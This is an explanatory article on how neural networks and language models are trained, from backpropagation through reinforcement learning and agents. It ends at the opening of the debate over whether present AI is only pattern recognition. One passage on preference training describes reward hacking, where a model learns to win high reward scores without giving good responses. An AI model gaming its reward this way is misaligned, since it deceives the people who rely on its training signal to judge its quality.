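# How deep learning works, and whether present AI is only pattern recognition

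## How a neural network learns from examples

Deep learning is a method of making software in which engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing the rules for a task. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changes these numbers until the function's outputs fit the examples. Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks. Researchers disagree about whether such systems only recognise the kinds of patterns in their training data, and whether that keeps them far from human-level intelligence (the ability to do, or learn to do, the range of mental work that people can).

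Researchers agree on what the fitting procedure is. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the four ingredients of any deep learning system: an architecture (the form of the function), the data, a task (a number that measures performance) and a learning rule that updates the adjustable numbers. A researcher can record every one of those numbers at every moment of training. Yet Simon and colleagues call the scientific understanding of the process primitive, and engineers still find most of their methods by trial and error. The equations are short, but the process is hard to understand because modern systems regularly have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers that interact.

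### Units, layers and weights

The smallest part of a network is a unit, or neuron, so named because its design borrows loosely from nerve cells. A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results (usually with one more constant, the bias) and passes the total z through a simple function with a bend in it. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

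ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) changes a negative total to 0 and leaves a positive total unchanged. Engineers used smoother curves for decades, but LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) noted in a *Nature* review that networks with many layers typically learn much faster with the ReLU.

A layer is a set of units that work side by side. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the layers between the raw input and the final output are the hidden layers. Mathematically, then, a network is a function inside a function inside a function. With two hidden layers it looks like this:

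f(x) = W3 · ReLU(W2 · ReLU(W1 · x + b1) + b2) + b3

Here x is the input (for example, the brightness of every pixel in a photograph), each W is a table of weights, and each b is a list of biases. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, though people often call them all "weights". "Deep" refers to the number of layers.

Depth would be useless without the bend in the ReLU. Multiplying by W1 and then by W2 gives the same result as multiplying once by a combined table, so a hundred layers without bends can do no more than one. A single layer without a bend could only produce straight-line relationships between inputs and outputs. If used to sort inputs into two classes, it could only divide the space of inputs along a flat boundary.

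### Loss, gradient descent and backpropagation

Before training, the weights are random and so the outputs are worthless. To improve them, the procedure needs a number for how wrong they are, the loss. If the network outputs y where the right answer is t, a common choice is half the squared error:

L = ½(y − t)²

The half is a convenience that makes the rate at which L changes with y exactly y − t. In practice, the loss is an average over many examples.

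LeCun and colleagues compare the loss to a hilly landscape in which the weights are the coordinates and the height is the error. Training goes downhill. For each weight, the gradient gives the amount by which the loss would rise if that weight grew very slightly. Gradient descent changes every weight a little in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Engineers choose the step size, also called the learning rate. Steps that are too small make training slow, while a step that is too large can jump over the valley and land higher on the other side.

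Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would give the gradient, but with a billion weights that means a billion runs for a single step. Backpropagation finds all the gradients in one backward sweep. It uses the chain rule from calculus, which says that rates along a chain multiply. If a small change in a moves b three times as far, and a small change in b moves c twice as far, then a small change in a moves c six times as far. Backpropagation begins at the output, where the rate is y − t, and works back one layer at a time. Crossing a connection multiplies the rate by that connection's weight. Crossing a ReLU multiplies it by 1 if the unit was active and by 0 if it was not. The gradient for any one weight is the rate at the connection's receiving end times the number sent into that connection. Several groups discovered backpropagation independently in the 1970s and 1980s.

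### One training step in full

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and no biases. The hidden unit computes h = ReLU(w1 · x), and the output is y = w2 · h. Suppose w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1, and the training data consist of a single example, in which the input is x = 2 and the right answer is 3.

Running the network forward gives h = ReLU(0.5 × 2) = 1 and y = 1 × 1 = 1. The answer is too low by 2, and the loss is ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2.

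The backward sweep starts at the output, where the rate is y − t = 1 − 3 = −2, so raising the output would lower the loss. The input to w2 was h = 1, so the gradient for w2 is −2 × 1 = −2. Going back across w2 multiplies the rate by 1, and the active ReLU leaves it unchanged, so the rate is still −2. The input to w1 was x = 2, so the gradient for w1 is −2 × 2 = −4. Both gradients are negative, so both weights should increase, and the loss is twice as sensitive to w1 as to w2.

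With a step size of 0.1, w1 becomes 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and w2 becomes 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Running the network forward again gives h = 1.8 and y = 2.16, and the loss drops from 2 to about 0.35. A second step brings the loss close to zero.

| | w1 | w2 | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After one step | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.16 | 0.35 |
| After two steps | 1.10 | 1.35 | 2.98 | 0.0003 |

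Training a large network repeats this arithmetic on an enormous scale, usually through stochastic gradient descent. The computer takes a small batch of examples, averages their gradients and adjusts the weights, then repeats this with new batches until the average loss stops falling. Each batch gives only a rough estimate of the gradient over all the data (hence "stochastic", or random), but LeCun and colleagues observe that this crude method finds good weights surprisingly quickly compared with far more elaborate methods.

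The small network was never given a rule that connects 2 to 3. Any pair of positive weights whose product is 1.5, such as 1.5 and 1 or 3 and 0.5, fits the example perfectly. The pair that training approaches depends on the starting weights.

### Training data, test data and generalisation

After its two steps, the small network outputs about 6 when given the input 4. That is correct if the underlying rule is "multiply by one and a half", but if the rule is "add one", the answer should be 5. The single example fits both rules, and the network outputs 6 only because its form, with no biases, allows no other kind of answer. More examples would rule out some possibilities, but any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, so something about the network or its training has to determine which one it follows.

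For this reason engineers split their data into training data, which they use to adjust the weights, and test data, which they use only to measure performance afterwards. A network generalises when it performs correctly on cases outside the training data. A network that does well on the training data but badly on the test data has overfitted, which means it has fitted accidents of the particular sample as well as, or instead of, the underlying pattern. Suppose ten measurements lie roughly along a straight line, each a little off because of measurement error. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all ten points exactly, but it will usually swing between them and predict an eleventh measurement worse than the straight line would.

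Large neural networks often generalise well, even though one might expect their billions of parameters to make them overfit badly. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, recalls a remark behind that expectation, attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that with four parameters he could fit an elephant and with five he could make it wiggle its trunk. Experiments on memorisation are needed to determine how much of the networks' success comes from memory.

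A test score measures performance only on the kinds of cases in the test. Engineers normally draw training and test data from the same source, so both follow the training distribution, which is the range and relative frequency of cases in that source. A classifier for photographs of pets may score 99% on new photographs from the same website but do badly on drawings or on photographs taken at night. Freeborn describes a small demonstration by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning. Marcus used a few even numbers to train a three-layer network to return whatever number it received. The network worked on other nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. Testing it only on even numbers would have suggested that it generalised perfectly.

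A neural network can generalise to some kinds of new examples and not to others, and much of the disagreement about present AI is over which kinds.

### What the layers come to detect

LeCun and colleagues explain the need for many layers using the Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have almost no pixels in common, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose and setting can match closely pixel for pixel. A classifier that adds up weighted pixels will therefore group the Samoyed with the wolf. It needs features that depend on the animal but not on its pose or the lighting.

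Deep networks build such quantities in stages. In the standard account, units in the first layer respond to edges at particular angles, units in the second respond to small arrangements of edges, later units respond to parts of familiar objects, and the last units respond to whole objects. Each of these learned detectors is called a feature. Sharing features makes this arrangement efficient, because a network can use the same wheel detector to recognize cars, buses and bicycles instead of learning each one from pixels.

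In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) checked this account against the weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They found line detectors and crude curve detectors feeding into better curve detectors, which feed into units for circles and more complex shapes. One unit detects cars by responding to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and windows in the upper part. For dogs' heads, the network has one pathway for heads facing left and a mirror-image pathway for heads facing right. The two suppress each other over several layers and then join in units that respond to a head facing either way. A much cruder method, such as detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, could have worked, and the researchers were somewhat surprised that gradient descent had produced the more orderly one.

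The evidence for the curve detectors is unusually good. Olah and colleagues generated images that activated the units as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. When they rotated real images, one detector's response weakened as the response of the next in the family grew. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of how it worked, and it behaved much like the learned one. A companion article, *Curve Detectors*, stresses that training rewarded correct image labels and had no target for curves. The detectors emerged because they helped the network label images.

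Other parts of the network are harder to interpret. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars, which have nothing obvious in common. Olah and colleagues also called their general claims about networks speculative, since most of the detailed work concerned one vision model. Still, in the parts that researchers have traced, the network has learned a procedure for breaking images down into features. This rules out the crude view that such systems classify each new photograph by comparing it with stored ones.

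### What "pattern recognition" means

Engineers used the term "pattern recognition" fairly narrowly, to mean assigning an input to one of several classes. A spam filter does this with emails, and a postal sorting machine does it with handwritten digits. For decades such systems had two parts. An expert designed a feature extractor by hand, deciding which measurements of the image or sound to take, and a comparatively simple learning program then sorted inputs by those measurements. In deep learning, the network also learns which measurements to take during training.

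The phrase later came to cover far more than sorting. Networks now produce sentences, pictures and computer programs, and people use "pattern" for any statistical regularity a network learns from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI systems as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data. Its examples of patterns include shapes, word associations and the style of 19th-century romantic poetry, which a suitably trained model can both recognise and write.

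In this wide sense, almost anything learned from data counts as a pattern. Freeborn borrows a definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, by which a pattern in some data is real if a description shorter than the full list of data supports predictions clearly better than chance. Freeborn's example of progress in understanding comes from astronomy, where Tycho Brahe recorded the planets' positions and Johannes Kepler then found that the planets move in ellipses. By Dennett's definition, Kepler's ellipse is a pattern in Brahe's tables, and the fact that emails with many exclamation marks are often spam is also a pattern.

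People who say that AI "only recognises patterns" therefore need to specify which patterns they mean. In the narrow sense, the statement places a real limit on a system, but it describes a spam filter much better than a program that writes programs. In the wide sense, the statement is nearly true by definition, and any conclusion about what such systems could eventually do would need a further premise.

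### A surface made of flat pieces

Geometry gives a more literal basis for describing neural networks as pattern fitters. The graph of a single ReLU unit with one input is two straight lines that meet at a bend. Adding such graphs together gives more straight lines and more bends, and so does feeding one unit into another. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) states the general fact that a composition of piecewise linear functions is still piecewise linear. With one input, the graph of a ReLU network of any size is therefore a series of joined straight segments. With two inputs, it is a surface of flat facets, like a cut gemstone. The same structure holds with thousands of inputs. The space of inputs divides into regions with flat sides, and inside each region the output is a plain weighted sum.

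The small network from the training example computes a function made of two straight pieces. Its output is 0 for every negative input and rises with a slope of about 1.5 for positive ones.

Freeborn trained a slightly larger one, with 697 parameters, to reproduce a smooth landscape with a central peak and a crater to one side. The training data were 262,144 points on a regular grid, and the procedure went through them 4,000 times. The learned surface follows the peak and the crater closely, and in a close view it visibly consists of flat patches stitched together. "Taken literally", Freeborn writes, neural networks "really are sophisticated curve fitters". (The description is exact for ReLU networks. Language models contain other operations that bend smoothly, but they too are functions fitted to data.)

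This supports the claim about mechanism, which is the first part of the view that AI is only pattern recognition. It gives much less support to the rest, because enough flat pieces can approximate practically anything, so knowing that a network is built from them doesn't settle what it represents. Freeborn calls networks curve fitters but argues that they often achieve a real though fragmented kind of understanding. Beyond its outermost bend, a ReLU network continues in a straight line forever, even if the true function does not, so its output can be wrong for unfamiliar inputs.

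The flat pieces also show what depth buys. Two ReLU units can draw a tent over the inputs from 0 to 1, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0:

T(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − ½)

A second layer with the same weights can take the output of this tent as its input. As x goes from 0 to 1, the first tent goes up and comes back down, so the second layer draws the tent twice, making four straight pieces. Each further layer doubles the number, so ten layers, with twenty hidden units in all, make 1,024 pieces. Twenty units in a single layer can make at most 21. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), Guido Montúfar and colleagues extended this kind of counting to networks with many inputs and attributed the advantage of depth to how each layer reuses and combines what earlier layers computed.

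1,024 is not a typical count, because those weights were chosen to produce it. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) that in a network with random starting weights, the average number of pieces along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units. In their experiments, the counts were also far below the exponential maximum after training. Deep networks can represent very intricate functions, but in practice they seem to use only a small part of that capacity.

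### What a network can represent and what training finds

The best-known theorem about neural networks is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko proved in 1989. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) states that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error, however small, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region. The network's units may use any continuous function that is not a polynomial.

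A few units can be combined to make a bump, like the tent above, as narrow and as tall as needed. Enough bumps side by side, each at the right height, will approximate any continuous curve.

Enthusiasts sometimes argue from this theorem that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can have it. Halverson points out that the theorem does not give the number of units needed for a given accuracy or say how to find the right weights. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, similarly accepts that the capacity to represent functions is not the limiting factor, but objects that the theorem does not show that training on finite data will arrive at the right function. The objection is sound, but it gives no reason to think that training will fail.

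Training can fail to reach perfect weights even when they exist, as the small network shows. If w1 starts at −0.5 instead of 0.5, the hidden unit receives −1 for the input 2 and outputs 0, so the network also outputs 0 and the loss is 4.5. Because the ReLU is inactive, both gradients are exactly 0, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

LeCun and colleagues recall that the field had largely abandoned neural networks by the late 1990s, partly because researchers believed gradient descent would get stuck at poor solutions that no small change to the weights could improve. In practice this rarely happens with large networks, which nearly always reach solutions of similar quality whatever their initial weights.

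Training does fail on some problems, though. The standard example is parity, the task of saying whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a version in which only some positions in the string counted and the network had to learn which. They gave the network one hidden layer with ten units for every position, more than enough to represent the answer. Accuracy fell as the strings grew longer, and at around 30 positions the network did no better than chance after any reasonable amount of training.

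Shoshani and Shamir (2025) explained why in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute parity exactly with only one more unit than there are relevant positions. But flipping any one of those positions flips the right answer, so a change of weights that helps with one string hurts with the string that differs from it only in that position, and over all strings the effects almost cancel. The gradient becomes exponentially small as the number of relevant positions grows. In the version of gradient descent that they analysed, which adds a little random noise to each step, the weights then wander at random. The data do contain enough information, since an ordinary method for solving linear equations can work out the relevant positions from a number of examples roughly proportional to the length of the string.

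Learning can also stall without getting trapped. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) examines parity in a different type of layered model, whose loss landscape provably lacks the false valleys that researchers used to fear. Learning can still stall halfway, where the landscape slopes down too gently for gradient descent to make progress.

It is less clear how much parity matters for ordinary tasks. Parity is close to the worst case for gradient descent, because identifying all but one of the relevant positions still leaves a guess no better than chance. Recognising animals is easier, since detecting fur already improves the guess. Shoshani and Shamir's proof also covers only a simple network with standard starting weights, and they note that a sufficiently contrived network can learn any parity.

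Changing the examples also helps. A person could work out parity by going along the string and keeping a running note of "odd" or "even", and each update is easy. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a much better guarantee for learning parity when the training data include intermediate steps than when they contain only the strings and final answers. The result concerns transformers, the type of network used in today's language models.

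## How language models are built, from next-word prediction to reasoning

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable every possible next piece is. To produce a reply, a computer runs the network, draws one of the likely next pieces, adds it to the text and repeats. Today's language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) for translating between languages. Engineers first train a transformer to predict text, then adjust the same weights so that the model follows instructions, gives answers people prefer and solves problems.

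### From text to vectors

A neural network works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The cuts depend on which strings of letters are common, so the fragments need not mean anything.

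The token numbers are only labels. For each one, the network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) in a table. This vector is the token's embedding, and training adjusts it like the network's other weights. In the 2017 transformer, each embedding had 512 numbers. Attention by itself compares tokens without regard to their order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a position-dependent vector to each embedding.

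The word "bat" has the same embedding in a text about caves as in a text about baseball. The layers that follow use the surrounding words to distinguish the animal from the baseball bat.

### Attention

Before transformers, the usual networks for text were recurrent. They read one word at a time and summarized everything so far in a fixed-size vector. Keller and Eisenmann point out that over the length of a novel, such a network has to compress or overwrite details from the early chapters. Attention avoids this by giving the network direct access to the vectors of all earlier tokens.

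For each token, the network multiplies the token's vector by three tables of weights, which gives three new vectors called the query, the key and the value. It then computes:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q is a table with the query of every token, one per row, and K and V hold the keys and values in the same way. The small T swaps K's rows and columns, so that QKᵀ multiplies every query by every key. Each product is a single score. To get it, the network multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The letter d stands for the count of numbers in a key. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

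In an example with two tokens, "baseball" and "bat", each query and key has four numbers, so √d = 2. The query of "bat" is (1, 1, 1, 1), the key of "baseball" is also (1, 1, 1, 1), and the key of "bat" is (1, −1, 1, −1). The scores are 4 and 0, which become 2 and 0 when divided by √d. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, their sum is about 8.39. "Baseball" gets a weight of 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88, and "bat" gets about 0.12.

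The output for "bat" is 0.88 times the value of "baseball" plus 0.12 times the value of "bat". Suppose the first number in a vector stands for sport and the second for animals. The embedding of "bat" is (1, 1), because the word could mean either. If the value of "baseball" is (1, −1) and the value of "bat" is (0, 0), the output is (0.88, −0.88). The network adds this to the embedding and gets (1.88, 0.12), which represents sport much more than animals. Real vectors are much longer, and most of their numbers have no such simple meaning.

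Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. If the numbers in the queries and keys are independent with a variance of 1, the scores have a variance of d, so their typical size grows with √d. Vaswani and colleagues used d = 64, so a gap of 8 between two scores would be ordinary. Without the division, softmax would turn that gap into weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such extreme weights made the gradients too small for the model to learn well. Dividing by 8 reduces the gap to 1 and gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

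When the network predicts the next token, it must not use the tokens that come later, so it sets their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of 0. With this masking, one run over a thousand-token document produces a prediction at every position, each based only on the text up to that point. A recurrent network has to process the same document one token at a time. This difference made it practical to train on far more text.

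### The rest of the network

An attention layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own weights. The 2017 design had eight in each layer. When Vaswani and colleagues inspected them, different heads had clearly learned different tasks, and many seemed to follow the grammar or meaning of the sentence.

A feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately, using the information that attention brought in from other tokens. In the 2017 design, this layer was a small ReLU network that expanded the vector's 512 numbers to 2,048 and then reduced them to 512 again. The original transformer stacked six such blocks in the half that produced the translation, and each block added its results to the vectors it received.

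After the last block, another table of weights turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. After "She swung the baseball", the token "bat" might get 0.95, with the remaining 0.05 spread over thousands of others. The computer usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

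### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model predicts each token in an enormous collection of text, and the loss for each token is

L = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 costs 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69. Confident mistakes are expensive, since a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn products into sums. Lowering the average loss is therefore the same as making the real text as a whole more probable.

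The gradient for the score of the token that actually came next is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The gradient for every other token's score is that token's probability. If the right token had a probability of 0.25, gradient descent raises its score in proportion to 0.75 and lowers all the others. Backpropagation then works out how to change the weights in every layer.

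The text already contains each next word the model has to predict, so nobody has to label it. *DeepSeek-R1*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books.

Predicting such text well takes many kinds of knowledge. A plural verb is more likely than a singular one after "The keys to the cabinet", even though the nearest noun is singular, so a model that has learned grammar has a lower loss than one that has only counted neighbouring words. After "The capital of Australia is", a model that splits its probability equally between Sydney and Canberra has a loss of 0.69, while one that has stored the fact has a loss close to zero.

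Learning procedures helps in the same way. There are 8,100 ways to multiply one two-digit number by another, few enough to memorise, but 81 million ways to multiply two four-digit numbers. A model that has learned how to multiply can predict answers to problems that never appeared in its training data. For any one problem, though, the loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, not on whether the model memorised or calculated it.

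Next-word prediction works better than researchers expected. Mikhail Belkin, who studies deep learning theory, said in MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* that he found it shocking that a model can learn language just by predicting the next word.

### Instructions and preferences

A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question, as a page of exam questions does, rather than with an answer. Engineers therefore train the model further on requests followed by good responses, which is called instruction tuning. The loss is still −ln(p), so this stage is also next-token prediction, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. Guo and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on the quality and variety of the examples, and argue that solutions written by people often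 leave out the checking and reconsidering that would be useful to learn from.

People often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one. In the next stage, raters compare pairs of responses, and engineers use their choices to train a second network, called a reward model, that gives each response a score. In the usual version, if the two scores are r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first response is

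1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A response that leads by 1 point thus has a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more probable. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training adjusts it towards whatever scored higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who select preferred responses.

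The rater can also be a language model. For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues had an earlier model compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They made sure the winning and losing answers were similar in length, because the reward model might otherwise have learned to favour long answers.

A reward model only approximates what people want. A language model trained against it for too long may learn to produce responses that get high scores without being good, a problem called reward hacking. Guo and colleagues found signs of this and used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

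### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Rewards can be more reliable in mathematics and programming, because a program can compare a final answer with the correct one or run code against tests. Guo and colleagues used such checks to train R1-Zero, an experimental model, from DeepSeek-V3-Base with no instruction tuning in between.

In each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. The solutions to one question differed because the computer drew the tokens at random. A program rewarded each solution for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required format. The training procedure then compared each solution with the others in its group:

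advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, and each correct solution scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

The weights now change much as they do in pretraining, except that the text is the model's own solution and the procedure multiplies the gradient by the advantage. For example, if a token in a correct solution had a probability of 0.25 when the model wrote it, the gradient for its score would be −0.75 in pretraining. Multiplying by the advantage of 1.73 gives about −1.30, so the step raises the score and makes the token more probable in that context. If the same token had been part of a wrong solution, the gradient would be about +0.43 and the step would make it less probable. Backpropagation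 combines these gradients from all the solutions into one change to the weights. The full formula also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalises drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model.

Every token in a correct solution gets the same credit, even if it belongs to a false start, so training needs many samples to separate useful steps from useless ones. If all 16 solutions are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The model must therefore solve a problem at least occasionally before it can improve on it. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

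Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million solutions. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew much longer and increasingly included checks and alternative approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common. The reward covered only the answer and the format, so these habits spread because they helped the model reach correct answers. But the habits may not have been new. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and many web pages of answers from OpenAI's models.

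R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make the finished model, R1, the team went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and alternated reinforcement learning with training on examples. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the second round of training on examples used about 800,000 of them, including the best of the model's own solutions. Guo and colleagues measured how each stage affected the model's ability to follow precise instructions (IFEval), its performance in competition mathematics (AIME) and how often a judge preferred its answers to another model's (AlpacaEval 2.0).

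| Version | Latest training stage | Instructions | Mathematics | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 46.6 | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1, first version | A few thousand examples | 71.7 | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1, second version | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 72.0 | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, third version | About 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning with checks and preferences | 83.3 | 79.8 | 87.6 |

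Reinforcement learning on checkable problems raised the mathematics score by 15 points but hardly changed how well the model followed instructions. The final stage did the most to make its answers more appealing.

### What written-out reasoning adds

Reasoning models, such as R1, write out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps help because a single run of a transformer passes information forward through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. If a calculation has no shortcut and needs more steps than those layers can carry out, with each step depending on the result of the one before, one run is not enough. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that even the best current models can't solve a complex problem in a single run.

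A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next run. The first layer can then use a result that took every layer to compute. To work out parity, for example, a model can write after each digit whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. For the string 1011 it writes "odd, odd, even, odd", and the same step works for a string of any length, as long as the model makes no mistakes. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can pass information through as many as a million layers in sequence.

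Reasoning models also adjust how much they write to suit the problem. R1 used more tokens on hard questions than on easy ones, although Guo and colleagues found that it still wrote far too much on some simple ones.

In every run, a language model also does computation that does not appear in its written steps. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing anything down. This amount may be growing. Fortune (2026) reported that part of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses "recurrent depth", in which the network sends its vectors through the same layers several times. But the technical writer Raschka treats the claims about Astra's design as rumours, and TNW (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complaining of "confused reporting".

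### Prompts, tools and agents

A model can also learn something new from its input without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt explains that a "blicket" is a broken umbrella, the model can use the word correctly for the rest of the conversation. Attention makes this possible, because the queries of later tokens can match the keys of the explanation's tokens and bring in their values. The model loses the new word once the explanation is no longer in the input. Prompts often include a few solved examples for the model to imitate, but these don't always help. R1 did consistently worse with them, and Guo and colleagues advised users simply to describe the problem.

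The input can be very long. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, accepts up to a million tokens of text and images, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

A language model by itself only produces tokens. The software around it, called a harness, gives it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Suppose a user asks for last week's average temperature in Oslo. The model writes a search request in a format the harness recognises, and the harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then writes a line of code to calculate the average. The harness runs the code and adds the result to the input, and the model writes its answer. R1 couldn't use search engines or calculators, but Guo and colleagues expected that reinforcement learning would soon fix that.

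An agent is a model in a harness that repeats this cycle to pursue a goal, with each action depending on the results of earlier ones. On long tasks, the harness may save notes in files or start more copies of the model, called subagents, to work on parts of the task. The same model can get quite different test scores in different harnesses.

None of this changes the weights, which normally stay fixed after release until the developer trains a new version. If one user corrects a mistake, the correction doesn't carry over to another user's conversation unless the harness saves it and adds it to the input. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so it depends on its input for anything that happened later. Some researchers consider fixed weights a serious obstacle to human-level intelligence.

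### Leading systems in late 2026

The leading systems combine all these parts. Anthropic pretrained Fable 5.1 on material from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before responding. Many models also handle images or sound, which they convert into tokens.

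Written-out reasoning has become standard. According to launch guidance quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 capabilities*, Fable 5 always reasons before it answers, and users can set how much effort it spends. The harness has grown too. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a later model, released in November, as an agent that can work for days on a loosely defined engineering problem, test its own work and coordinate more than a thousand subagents.

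The weights are only one part of such a product. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic gives Fable stricter safeguards, so Fable may not answer a biology question that Mythos answers.

### "It only predicts the next word"

People who regard present AI as mere pattern recognition often say that a language model "only predicts the next word". This is accurate for pretraining, where the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next in the text. A finished model still works by computing a probability for each possible next token.

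After reinforcement learning, these probabilities are no longer just estimates of how a text would continue. When R1-Zero wrote a solution, it had no existing text to predict, and training made the solution's tokens more probable if the solution passed the check. Similarly, one chess program might predict the probability that a human player would choose each move, while another might give high probabilities to the moves that tend to win. A reasoning model combines both approaches, since it starts from predictions of human text and training then shifts its probabilities towards whatever solves the problem.

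Keller and Eisenmann set reinforcement learning aside when they describe next-token prediction as the training objective of language models. The phrase "next-token prediction" also leaves out the harness, the software that carries out the model's commands. When an agent writes a command to test a program, the harness runs the test and adds the result to the model's input, even if the model had given that result a very low probability.

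## The case that present AI is bounded pattern recognition

Many critics of present AI hold that a language model only matches and recombines patterns from its training data. On this view, the model does well only when a new case resembles that data, and it doesn't understand what the words are about. They think bigger networks and more data widen the range of cases it handles well but don't change the kind of system it is, so human-level intelligence will need something else. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Tech Brew (2021), "At the base, this technology is about pattern recognition."

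Defenders of parts of this view include Judea Pearl and Yann LeCun, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. But the defenders' arguments are quite different from one another, and each supports only some of what people usually conclude from it.

### Four separate claims

| Claim | What it asserts about present AI systems |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | They work by fitting statistical patterns |
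| Range | They work only on cases close to their training data |
| Content | They hold surface associations and no model of what the data are about |
| Distance | They are therefore far from human-level intelligence |

None of these claims follows, as stated, from the one above it, although people often present them as a chain of inferences.

A formula fitted to a narrow range of data can be accurate outside that range. Suppose a physicist times falling stones for up to three seconds and uses the results to fit the number c in the formula distance = c × time². This is curve fitting with one adjustable number. If air resistance is negligible, the formula also gives the right distance for ten seconds, because it has the right form.

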